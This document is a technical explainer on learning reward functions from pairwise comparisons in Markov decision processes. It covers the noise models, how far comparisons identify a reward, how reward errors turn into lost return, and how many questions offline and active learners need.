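# Active preference-based reward learning in Markov decision processes: how many comparisons are needed and which basis to choose

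## The problem of learning a reward by asking which of two behaviours is better

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. Someone has to define the reward first, as a function that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In preference-based reward learning, the learner instead shows a person pairs of behaviours, asks which behaviour in each pair is better, and works out a reward function that would explain the answers. In the active form, the learner uses the answers so far to choose the next pair.

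Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, gave three reasons why people find it hard to specify rewards as numbers. A person who knows that one outcome is better than another often cannot say by how much. A reward function needs a value for every state and action, which can mean hundreds of entries. People also tend to confuse the value of a situation in itself with the value of the situations it leads to. Comparisons ease the first difficulty most directly, since the person only has to recognise the better behaviour.

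### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. The starting state is drawn from a fixed distribution. At each step the agent observes the current state and takes an action. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state, the action and the step. The reward function assigns a number between 0 and R_max to every state-action pair at every step, so it consists of HSA numbers. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) uses this finite version. Several older papers let the process run forever and shrink later rewards by a constant discount factor.

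A trajectory, written τ, is one complete run of H state-action pairs, and its return u(τ) is the sum of their rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step, possibly at random. Because of chance, one policy can produce many trajectories, and its value is the average return over them. An optimal policy has the highest possible value. A policy's suboptimality is how far its value falls below that optimum under the true reward, and the policy is near-optimal when this gap is at most a small tolerance ε.

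The smallest useful case has two states, two actions and a single step. Drago and colleagues use an MDP of this shape to illustrate their definitions. Give its four state-action pairs the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Trajectory | State | Action | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ1 | s1 | a1 | 0 |
| τ2 | s1 | a2 | 1 |
| τ3 | s2 | a1 | 2 |
| τ4 | s2 | a2 | 3 |

With one step, each trajectory is a single state-action pair and its return equals its reward. If the two starting states are equally likely, the best policy takes a2 in both and has value (1 + 3)/2 = 2. A policy that takes a1 in s1 and a2 in s2 has value 1.5, so its suboptimality is 0.5. The learner knows everything in the table except the last column.

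### Comparison queries and two models of the answer

A comparison query is a pair of trajectories (τ, τ′). The person replies with one bit: 1 for the first trajectory, 0 for the second. To learn anything from that bit, the learner needs an assumption about how answers depend on returns. Drago and colleagues write it in the general form

P(τ ≻ τ′) = g(u(τ) − u(τ′)),

where the left side is the probability that the person prefers τ to τ′. The function g never falls as the gap in return grows, and it satisfies g(x) + g(−x) = 1, so the two possible answers have probabilities that sum to one.

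In the noise-free model, g is a step function equal to 1 for a positive gap, 0 for a negative gap and 1/2 for a tie. The better trajectory always wins, so asking about the same unequal pair twice is pointless. The answer also doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so in the small example τ4 beats τ3 with the same certainty as it beats τ1.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, makes g the sigmoid function:

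P(τ ≻ τ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(τ) − u(τ′)))).

Chess ratings rest on the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the chance that one defeats the other. For the six pairs in the example, the two models give these probabilities that the better trajectory wins:

| Gap in return | Pairs | Noise-free | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | τ2 over τ1, τ3 over τ2, τ4 over τ3 | 1 | 0.73 |
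| 2 | τ3 over τ1, τ4 over τ2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | τ4 over τ1 | 1 | 0.95 |

A person who fits the Bradley-Terry model therefore picks the worse of τ1 and τ2 about 27 times in 100, and the worse of τ1 and τ4 about 5 times in 100. These mistakes are useful because a learner can use their frequency to recover the size of the gap as well as its direction. If it repeats a question often enough to estimate the probability of picking the better behaviour at 0.73, it can invert the formula to get a gap of ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

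The model also gives rewards a unit. Multiplying all four rewards by ten leaves the optimal policy the same but raises the smallest gap to 10, so the person errs on it only about once in 22,000 answers. R_max, the largest reward a single step can give, therefore partly measures how consistently the person can answer.

Both models, as used here, assume that the person judges a trajectory by adding up its step rewards. Drago and colleagues assume this to keep the problem tractable. If each trajectory could have its own unrelated score, the learner would have to estimate (SA)^H separate values. With S = 10 states, A = 5 actions and H = 10 steps, additive rewards reduce the number of unknowns from almost 10^17 to 500.

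### Why human answers are the scarce resource

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-documented early figures on the time and money needed to collect answers. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking an average of 3 to 5 seconds per answer. The robot tasks used 700 answers each and the games 5,500, which came to between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment. The answers covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, but 5,000 of them still cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing on an Atari game.

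A person could judge those clips at a glance. Some answers take much more work, even for a machine. In one of Regan and Boutilier's test problems, which divides computing resources among servers, a server must run an intensive optimisation and simulation to calculate the value it would get from a given allocation.

Query complexity, the usual measure in this field, is the number of answers the learner needs, and it excludes the steps the agent takes in the environment. Drago and colleagues go further and assume the learner can construct any trajectory without effort. They acknowledge this as a limitation, since a real agent may have to work to reach the states its questions involve.

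### Active and offline querying

Offline querying fixes the whole list of questions before the first answer arrives. Active querying, also called online querying, chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose that in the small example, with noise-free answers, the person prefers τ2 to τ1 and then τ3 to τ2. An active learner can infer that τ3 beats τ1 and skip that question. An offline learner has to include it from the start, because if τ2 had beaten both of the others, the first two answers would not have shown whether τ1 or τ3 was better.

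Active querying can also help by updating the questions as the agent's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues tested the two benefits separately, using simulated answers. Gathering all comparisons at the start of training gave poor results. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volleys endlessly. The early comparisons covered only part of what the agent would later do, and the learned reward was unreliable outside it.

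Selecting which pairs to ask about helped less reliably than asking about fresh behaviour. The standard version of their method trained three reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but in some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. The gain from fresh behaviour isn't available in a small MDP where the learner can construct any trajectory from the outset, so any saving from active querying there has to come from the information in the answers.

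### Two meanings of "basis"

"Basis" has two uses in this subject. One is a query basis, a smallest set of comparisons whose answers determine the rewards compatible with the person's preferences. In the example, under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probabilities for τ1 against τ2, τ2 against τ3 and τ3 against τ4 suffice, because every other gap is a sum of two or more of these three gaps.

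A feature basis is a set of d features whose weighted sum is assumed to equal the reward. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (2016), give a toy case in which activities such as biking and reading count as either "sportive" or "artistic", so the learner needs two weights instead of a separate reward for each activity in each place. A poor query basis wastes answers, but a poor feature basis can make the true reward impossible to learn, however many answers the learner gets.

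### Early work, 2009 to 2017

Some early work from decision analysis treated everything in the MDP as known except the rewards. Regan and Boutilier's method, first presented at a conference in 2009, keeps an upper and a lower bound on each reward and asks questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?". To choose a question, it computes the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards still within the bounds. It then asks about a state-action pair with wide bounds that is visited often by either this policy or the policy that could outperform it by the most.

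On random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions (50 unknown rewards), simulated answers led to a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100 on average. By the end, the bounds on the rewards still had about two thirds of their initial total width, but this remaining uncertainty made no difference to acting well in the MDP being solved.

To answer bound questions, people still have to think in numbers. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) uses comparisons instead, and assumes that the order of the rewards is known but their sizes are not. Its algorithm is based on value iteration, a standard procedure that repeatedly improves its estimate of each state's value. The algorithm consults a human tutor only when earlier answers do not settle which of two options is better. A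 typical question is whether receiving rewards r1 and r3 is at least as good as receiving r2 twice. Each answer rules out some possible reward functions, and Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A follow-up, *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, reduced the number further by delaying questions, since the tutor does not have to rank two options if a third turns out to beat both.

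Roboticists turned to comparisons for tasks that people could neither score nor demonstrate. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where the goal is defined for the whole swarm and no one knows what to reward in a single robot. Their agent shows one new behaviour per round, and an expert ranks it against the best so far. They tested it on a simulated cancer-treatment problem and on "mountain car", in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In both, after about 15 rounds the agent matched inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration.

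The same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, reduced each question to a comparison of two short runs from the same starting state. On mountain car, 50 chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On two of their four tasks, balancing a bicycle and swinging up a two-link robot, choosing the questions made little difference because random ones already worked well. In both papers a program answered in place of the expert, so these counts are weak evidence of how many answers a real person would have to give.

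*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) extended active comparison to continuous trajectories in a driving simulation. The method constructs each pair from scratch to rule out as much of the remaining set of reward functions as possible. It converged faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions. The team proved a bound on the number of rounds, then tried the method with people.

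Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep neural networks in the same year. By having people compare short clips, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, in less than ten times the human time. In the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more uneven. With human answers, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but on the driving game Enduro it outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, apparently because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from about 900 answers collected in under an hour. Interest in the method grew again with the rise of large language models.

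Most of this work measures success by the final policy. Drago and colleagues set the stricter goal of learning a reward function that reproduces the person's preferences for every pair of trajectories, including those the best policy would never produce. They want the reward to stay accurate when the agent moves to a new setting, for instance from a simulator to a physical robot, and they ask how the number of answers needed grows with S, A and H.

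## What comparisons determine, and how reward errors become worse behaviour

If a person answered every possible comparison as often as the learner liked, more than one reward function would still fit all the answers. Drago and colleagues call the rewards that fit the compatible reward set. For a given function g from gaps in return to answers, it contains every reward function r that satisfies

P(τ ≻ τ′) = g(u_r(τ) − u_r(τ′)) for every pair of trajectories (τ, τ′),

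where u_r(τ) is the return of τ when r supplies the step rewards. The true reward always belongs to the set. How many others belong depends on g, and therefore on how the person makes mistakes.

### Bradley-Terry answers leave one constant per step

As the previous section showed, a learner that knows a Bradley-Terry preference probability p can recover the gap in return between the two trajectories, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the trajectories match at every step except step h, where one contains the pair (s, a) and the other contains (s′, a′), the rewards at all the other steps cancel and the gap equals r_h(s, a) − r_h(s′, a′). Repeating this with other pairs gives the learner every difference between two rewards at the same step.

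Comparisons determine the rewards at each step up to an additive constant, which can differ between steps. Every trajectory contains exactly one state-action pair at step h, so adding a constant c_h to all the rewards at that step adds c_h to every return and changes no preference probability. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the comparisons fix 490 independent differences among the 500 rewards and leave 10 constants free. In the four-trajectory example from the previous section, the rewards compatible with the comparisons are c, c + 1, c + 2 and c + 3 for any number c.

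These constants do not affect the agent's choices. Every policy takes H steps and collects the same extra total, so the differences in value between policies do not change. If runs could end early, a bonus at every step would favour long runs, but comparing a short run with a long one would then also reveal the size of the bonus.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when it matters that data leaves the reward ambiguous. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result. With Bradley-Terry answers, it is harmless for finding an optimal policy but not for determining whether a single state-action pair is worth more than zero.

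### Noise-free answers give only an order

With noise-free answers, the learner sees which return is higher but not by how much, so any reward that puts all the trajectories in the same order as the true reward is compatible. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number or adding constants preserves the order, and stretching some gaps far more than others often does too. In the four-trajectory example, the rewards 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 3 fit as well as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Bradley-Terry probabilities contain more information than the order, because the order follows from which probabilities exceed one half, but the probabilities can't be worked out from the order.

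A ranking of trajectories is sometimes enough to find the best policy. In the four-trajectory example, the best policy takes the preferred action in each state, regardless of how much better that action is. The same holds over many steps if the starting state is fixed and actions have deterministic outcomes, because each deterministic policy then produces a single trajectory, and the best policy produces the top-ranked one. When outcomes are random, a ranking may not be enough, because the agent has to weigh good outcomes against bad ones, which depends on how much better or worse they are.

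Suppose a risky action gives a return of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and a safe action gives x for certain. For any x between 0 and 1, the person ranks the outcomes 1, x, 0.

| | x = 0.4 | x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the outcomes | 1, x, 0 | 1, x, 0 |
| Average return of the risky action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average return of the safe action | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Best action | risky | safe |
| Bradley-Terry chance of preferring 1 to x | 0.65 | 0.60 |
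| Bradley-Terry chance of preferring x to 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Noise-free answers are identical in the two columns, so the agent can't learn from them which action is better, however many it gets. A wrong guess loses 0.1 in either column, and the loss approaches 0.5 as x approaches 1 if the agent gambles. Bradley-Terry answers differ between the columns. The safe action is better exactly when the person picks x over 0 more often than 1 over x, but the learner has to distinguish choice frequencies of 60% and 65% to detect this.

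*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) gives the condition under which an ordering of trajectories is enough to determine which of two policies is better. Suppose we list the trajectories from best to worst and, for each policy, keep a running total of their probabilities. One policy is at least as good as the other under every set of scores that respects the order if and only if its running total is at least as high at every point in the list. For the outcomes 1, x, 0, the risky action has running totals of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the safe action has 0, 1 and 1. The risky action's total is higher after the first outcome and lower after the second, so the order alone doesn't determine which action is better.

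One of their examples has three trajectories. One policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another with probabilities 0.8, 0 and 0.2. If the trajectories score 4, 2 and 0, the policies are worth 3 and 3.2. Lowering the worst score to −2 keeps the trajectories in the same order but reduces the second policy's value to 2.8. Which policy is better therefore depends on how bad the worst trajectory is, which can't be determined from the order alone.

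Longer trajectories can recover some of the missing reward sizes. If the agent faces the risky choice twice in one run, with the same rewards each time, the person can compare one success and one failure with two safe outcomes. The returns are 1 and 2x, so a single noise-free answer shows whether x exceeds 0.5. The tutor in Weng and Zanuttini's algorithm answers questions of the same form. This works only if the learner can construct such a run and the person judges runs by the sum of their rewards.

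### Counting wins between policies

A learner might try to avoid the problem by comparing policies directly, repeatedly showing the person one run from each and counting which policy's runs they prefer more often. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that this can fail when the answers are noise-free. In their example, one policy returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 0.01. The first policy has ten times the expected return, but the person prefers its run only one time in ten. As in the risky-action example, the cause is that the answers depend only on the order of the outcomes. That order would be the same if the sure return were 0.2 instead of 0.01, but the second policy would then be better.

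Xu and colleagues also proved that comparison results can form a cycle, so that no policy beats all the others. For example, one policy's return may be equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, a second's 1, 6 or 8, and a third's 3, 5 or 7. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9, although all three average 5. An optimal policy in the usual sense still exists in such cases, but counting wins won't identify it.

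Their algorithms therefore also assume that the better of two policies wins a comparison with a probability that exceeds one half by an amount at least proportional to its lead in value. They proved that this holds if the probability of preferring one run to another increases linearly with the difference in return. It also holds when actions have deterministic outcomes and the answers are either noise-free or wrong at a fixed rate.

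When applied to single runs, the Bradley-Terry model is close to linear but not exactly so. With a sure return of 0.099 in the example, the gamble is still slightly better, with a value of 0.1, but a person who follows the model prefers the gamble's run only 49.9% of the time. A learner can avoid this error by estimating the rewards and then averaging them over each policy's outcomes.

### Choosing when many rewards fit

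When several rewards fit the answers, most methods pick one and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this choice is arbitrary and made without estimating the loss that could result. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. This loss also measures how uninformative the answers are for the task, so the learner can use it to decide whether to collect more.

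In the risky-action example, the learner knows only that x lies between 0 and 1. Always gambling could lose up to 0.5 if x is close to 1, and always playing safe could lose as much if x is close to 0. Choosing between the two actions with a coin flip loses at most 0.25, so it is the robust policy.

Lazzati and Metelli tested their approach on a simulated three-lane road, where an agent passes balls, squares and triangles. An imaginary person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. From six pieces of her feedback, a mix of demonstrations, trajectory comparisons and policy comparisons, the learner had to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39, but rewards that fitted the feedback gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from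 an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by up to 1.64.

Halving the worst case is a real gain, but the range still includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback did not show which policy Alice preferred. The robust method makes the best use of weak evidence and also measures the remaining uncertainty.

If the learner has to output a reward, the most robust one may not fit the answers. For example, if x could only be 0.4 or 0.6, the value 0.5 would have the smallest worst-case error even though it is certainly wrong. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only compares two policies, and other uses would need their own algorithms.

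### When people score whole trajectories

If people do not add up step rewards, the learner must learn (SA)^H unrelated scores, one for each trajectory, instead of HSA rewards. A trajectory that never appears in a question could then rank anywhere, so the learner has to show every trajectory at least once. Each question compares two trajectories, so the learner needs at least half as many questions as there are trajectories. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is about 5 × 10^16 questions, which would take about six billion years at four seconds each.

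The alternative is to use step rewards anyway and accept some error. Drago and colleagues (2025) look for the step rewards whose returns come closest to the person's scores. They scale the scores from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best, and write η* for the smallest sum, over all trajectories, of squared differences between returns and scores. If the person can rank every trajectory, a policy that is optimal for the closest-fitting step rewards loses at most 2√η*.

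A small example shows what the substitution can cost. Suppose a person gives a score of 1 to a run that completes two tasks and 0 to a run that completes one or neither. The closest additive score is 0.5 for each completed task, minus 0.25:

| Tasks completed | Person's score | Closest additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| One (either) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The agent can either complete one task for certain or take a gamble that completes both with probability 0.49 and neither otherwise. Under the additive score, the certain option is worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.24, so the agent takes the certain option. Under the person's own score, the certain option is worth 0 and the gamble 0.49, so the agent's choice loses nearly half of the range of scores.

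The four outcomes each have an error of 0.25, so the squared errors sum to 0.25 and the theorem bounds the loss at 2√0.25 = 1. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound of twice the largest error on any single trajectory. Here that bound is 0.5, which is almost exactly what the agent loses.

The gap between the two limits grows with the number of trajectories. No loss can exceed 1 on this scale, so the limit 2√η* is informative only when η* is below 1/4. With 10^17 trajectories, the typical error would have to be around one part in a billion to meet that condition. For long runs, the limit based on the largest error is more useful.

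The method starts from an order alone and adjusts the scores and the step rewards together to bring them as close as possible to each other. The theorem then limits the loss as measured by the adjusted scores. The loss as measured by the person's own scores could be larger, because two sets of scores with the same order can have different best policies, as the risky-action example showed.

Drago and colleagues (2026) cite this theorem to argue that using step rewards lowers performance only slightly when people actually score whole trajectories. That is true when the additive fit is close for every trajectory, but the two-task example shows that the fit need not be close.

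### From reward errors to lost return

The same reasoning applies when the person does add up step rewards but the learner has estimated them imperfectly. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, and suppose they differ by at most e for every state, action and step. Over H steps the errors add up to at most He, so the values V(π; r) and V(π; r̂) differ by at most He for any policy π.

Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one. The suboptimality of π̂ splits into three parts:

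V(π*; r) − V(π̂; r) = [V(π*; r) − V(π*; r̂)] + [V(π*; r̂) − V(π̂; r̂)] + [V(π̂; r̂) − V(π̂; r)].

The first bracket is at most He, because it compares the same policy under the two rewards, and so is the third. The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ is the best policy under r̂. Therefore

V(π*; r) − V(π̂; r) ≤ 2He.

The factor of 2 appears because the learner can underrate the best policy and overrate another at the same time. To guarantee a loss of at most ε, it has to know every reward to within ε/(2H), so longer tasks need more accurate rewards. The free constants from the Bradley-Terry model don't count as errors, and the learner can choose them to make e as small as possible.

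In some environments, the loss can come close to the limit of 2He. Suppose an agent chooses between two lanes at the first step and stays in its lane for all 10 steps. The good lane gives a reward of 0.59 per step and the bad lane 0.40. A learner that underestimates the good lane by 0.1 and overestimates the bad lane by 0.1 estimates them at 0.49 and 0.50, so it picks the bad lane. It loses 0.19 at every step, or 1.9 in total, against a limit of 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2. With the same errors, the loss approaches 2 as the gap between the lanes' true rewards approaches 0.2 from below.

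Reward errors often cause no loss, though. In the same example, the learner would have ranked the lanes correctly and lost nothing if its errors had been below 0.095. In general, if every deterministic policy is either optimal or worse than optimal by at least Δ, the learner finds an optimal policy when 2He < Δ.

### Accuracy everywhere or only where it matters

The 2He limit treats every state-action pair alike, but an error only costs something if it affects where the agent goes. Write d*_h(s, a) for the chance that π* visits (s, a) at step h, and d̂_h(s, a) for the same chance under π̂. A similar argument gives the sharper limit

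V(π*; r) − V(π̂; r) ≤ Σ (d*_h(s, a) − d̂_h(s, a)) × (r_h(s, a) − r̂_h(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. Pairs that both policies visit equally often drop out, including all the pairs that neither visits.

Policy optimisation, the more common goal in this field, benefits from this. Drago and colleagues describe it as needing an accurate reward only in the part of the environment that the optimal policy visits. Strictly, errors elsewhere can be large, but they must not make a poor option look better than the best one. If the learned reward is exact in the good lane but far too high in the bad one, the agent will take the bad lane.

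This goal takes far fewer answers to reach, and Drago and colleagues accept that identifying the whole reward tends to take more. Regan and Boutilier's early experiments suggested the same, since their learner found an optimal policy while most of its uncertainty about the rewards remained.

The extra accuracy helps when the environment changes. With a third lane that gives a reward of 0.10 per step, a learner that knows the first lane is best has no reason to compare the other two. If roadworks then close the first lane, it may choose the lane with a reward of 0.10 over the one with 0.40 and lose 3 in reward over 10 steps. A learner that knows all three rewards to within 0.1 would still choose correctly, because the gap of 0.30 is larger than any error it could make in comparing them. The limit 2He does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same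 states, actions, number of steps and true reward.

Comparisons can achieve this accuracy in a single environment only because Drago and colleagues let the learner show any sequence of state-action pairs, including sequences the environment could never produce. Showing only possible runs leaves another kind of ambiguity. For example, a reward could include a form of potential shaping that adds a bonus to any action leading into a certain state and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves. The two cancel over a complete run, so no comparison can detect them. If the environment changes and the action now leads somewhere else, they no longer cancel and may mislead the agent.

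Observing behaviour in several environments is one way to remove such ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose those environments. Their learner infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations instead of from comparisons, and picks the transition probabilities for each demonstration. The expert favours better actions but acts with a known amount of randomness, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the one where a demonstration would add the most new information.

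Villin and colleagues proved that, after this first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. This is faster than 2He implies, since 2He is proportional to the error in the estimated reward, and that error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. In their setting, the loss falls with the square of the error, because a policy with some built-in randomness changes gradually with the reward instead of jumping from one action to another.

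For an environment outside the available set, their limit has an extra term that more demonstrations can't remove. It covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect the demonstrations in any of the available ones.

In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes with 49 states each. A version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the non-goal squares were worth the same.

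Another experiment measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, using two kinds of training set with 10 environments each:

| How the learner chose training environments | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling through all of them | 0.032 | 0.196 |
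| One fixed environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

In the evenly varied set, nearly all the benefit came from having several environments, and choosing among them added little. Choice mattered more in the uneven set, where some environments gave much the same information as others. In both sets, the version without a first phase did at least as well as the version with one, although the proofs cover only the version with one. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the experts were simulated.

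### What happened when the tolerance was very loose

Drago and colleagues ran simulations of their own to see how the accuracy of the learned reward affects the policy. They generated random MDPs with 5 steps, drew each reward at random between 0 and R_max, and simulated Bradley-Terry answers. Their algorithm takes a tolerance ε, which here limits the error in the reward and not the loss in value. They varied it from 0.01 to 7.5, computed the best policy for each learned reward, and measured its value under the true one. With 3 states and 3 actions, the averages over five MDPs were:

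| R_max | Optimal value | Value at ε = 0.01 | Value at ε = 2.5 | Value at ε = 7.5 | Lost at ε = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.576 | 3.576 | 3.575 | 3.572 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 10.727 | 10.727 | 10.727 | 10.723 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 17.878 | 17.878 | 17.878 | 17.847 | 0.17% |

With 5 states and 5 actions, no tolerance caused any loss to three decimal places.

A tolerance of 7.5 guarantees nothing, because the 2He limit would allow a loss of 2 × 5 × 7.5 = 75, while the largest possible return, at R_max = 5, is 25. In the problems with 3 states and 3 actions, a learner could meet the tolerance without asking any questions by setting every reward to R_max/2. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, so the agent could then act at random. That would earn about 2.5 on average when R_max is 1, compared with the 3.572 the algorithm earned.

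It did so because its actual errors were far smaller than the tolerance. Drago and colleagues attribute this to their worst-case analysis, which sets how many times the algorithm repeats each question. The formula in their proof requires more than 3,000 answers to each question in the smallest problems with R_max = 1, even when ε = 7.5. That is enough to estimate each gap in reward to within a few hundredths.

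The simulations therefore show that the rule for repeating questions is very cautious, at least on problems like these. They provide much less evidence about the limit 2He, because the tables give the tolerance and not the actual error e that the limit uses. Also, the next state in a random MDP depends only weakly on the action, so one bad choice rarely commits the agent to a long series of them, unlike in the lane example. Each policy ran in the environment the algorithm had computed it for, so the simulations did not test whether an accurate reward helps when the environment changes.

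## How many questions are needed when answers contain no noise

If the person never errs, the learner needs to ask each question only once, so what matters is the number of different questions. Drago and colleagues prove two lower bounds on that number, one for offline learners and one for active learners. A third result describes how much harm it does to leave out a necessary question. All three results assume the learner must reproduce the person's preference for every pair of trajectories. The counts also assume that no two trajectories have equal returns, because a person who follows the noise-free model answers ties at random, and a single answer can't reveal a tie.

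The simplest useful question compares two trajectories that differ at only one step. The answer shows which of the two state-action pairs at that step has the higher reward. Each step has SA state-action pairs, and a compatible reward must rank them correctly.

### A fixed list has to include every pair

An offline learner needs at least H × SA(SA − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair of the SA items at each step. If the learner omits the comparison between items x and y at some step, there is a reward function under which every other item at that step ranks either above both or below both, so comparing x or y with those items can't determine which of the two is higher. Questions that vary several steps at once don't help either, because if the gap between x and y is tiny, the differences at the other steps determine the answer.

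With 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, there are 25 items and 300 pairings per step, or 1,500 questions in total. At four seconds per answer, a person would need an hour and 40 minutes to answer them all.

The list is long because it has to work for every possible reward. For any one reward, 24 comparisons between neighbours would prove the order at a step, but which 24 depends on the reward, so an offline learner can't pick them in advance.

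### An active learner can sort

An active learner can build a ranking by inserting one item at a time. Suppose it has ranked 15 items and must place a sixteenth. It compares the new item with the middle one, which leaves seven items to consider, then with the middle one of those, and so on. This takes four questions, compared with 15 if it checked the new item against every ranked item.

Drago and colleagues derive their lower bound for active learners from the known lower bound for sorting. Any learner that finds the order at a step has sorted SA items, so it needs on the order of SA log2(SA) comparisons. Doing this for all H steps takes on the order of H × SA log2(SA) comparisons.

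Twenty-five items can be arranged in 25! orders, or about 1.6 × 10^25. Each answer has two possible values, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k orders. To identify the correct order, the learner needs at least log2(25!) ≈ 83.7 answers, which means at least 84 questions per step, or 420 if it sorts the five steps separately.

A sorting method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 comes close to this. It takes at most 86 comparisons for 25 items, so 430 questions would order all five steps. That is less than a third of the offline total, and the advantage grows with the number of items per step. With 100 items per step, the offline limit is 4,950 questions per step and the active limit is 525.

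A learner could guess the order correctly and confirm it with 24 answers. But if all orders are equally likely, no method can average fewer than 83.7 answers, so the figure of 84 is not limited to unlucky cases.

### What one missing comparison can do

According to Drago and colleagues' third result, omitting a single necessary comparison can leave a reward error as large as R_max. They prove this by taking two trajectories that are neighbours in the person's order and removing the question that compares them. The remaining answers fit a reward that gives almost zero to one trajectory and almost R_max to the other, but they also fit a reward with those values swapped. Because noise-free answers reveal only order, the learner can't tell whether the unresolved pair is nearly tied or far apart. Drago and colleagues conclude that the worst-case error is either zero or R_max.

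However, the figure of R_max doesn't match the paper's own definition of error, which is the Hausdorff distance between the set of rewards that fit all the person's preferences and the set that fit the answers collected so far. This distance is the furthest that any reward in one set can be from the nearest reward in the other.

One example is a one-step problem with one state, two actions and R_max = 1, in which the person prefers a1. A learner that has asked no questions might choose rewards of 0 for a1 and 1 for a2. The nearest rewards with the correct order are just above 0.5 for a1 and just below 0.5 for a2, so the distance is 0.5, or R_max/2. The correct order also allows rewards of 1 and 0, which are a full unit away, but the distance is measured to the nearest ones. It can never exceed R_max/2, because shrinking any reward with the correct order towards the constant R_max/2 preserves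 that order, and the constant is within R_max/2 of every possible reward.

Even after this correction, the measure is so coarse that a learner that skips one question can do as badly on it as a learner that asks none. In a one-step problem with 25 items, a learner that asks 299 of the 300 offline questions can be left with a distance of R_max/2, the same distance as a learner that asks no questions.

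In their abstract, Drago and colleagues describe the consequence of asking too few questions as "arbitrarily large suboptimality". The theorem is about distance between rewards, though, and the return an agent loses can be anything from nothing to R_max in a one-step problem. With R_max = 1:

| Items the learner did not compare | True rewards | Distance between reward sets | Return lost by a wrong guess |
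|---|---|---|---|
| The two actions in one state | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The two actions in one state | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| The only action in each of two starting states | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

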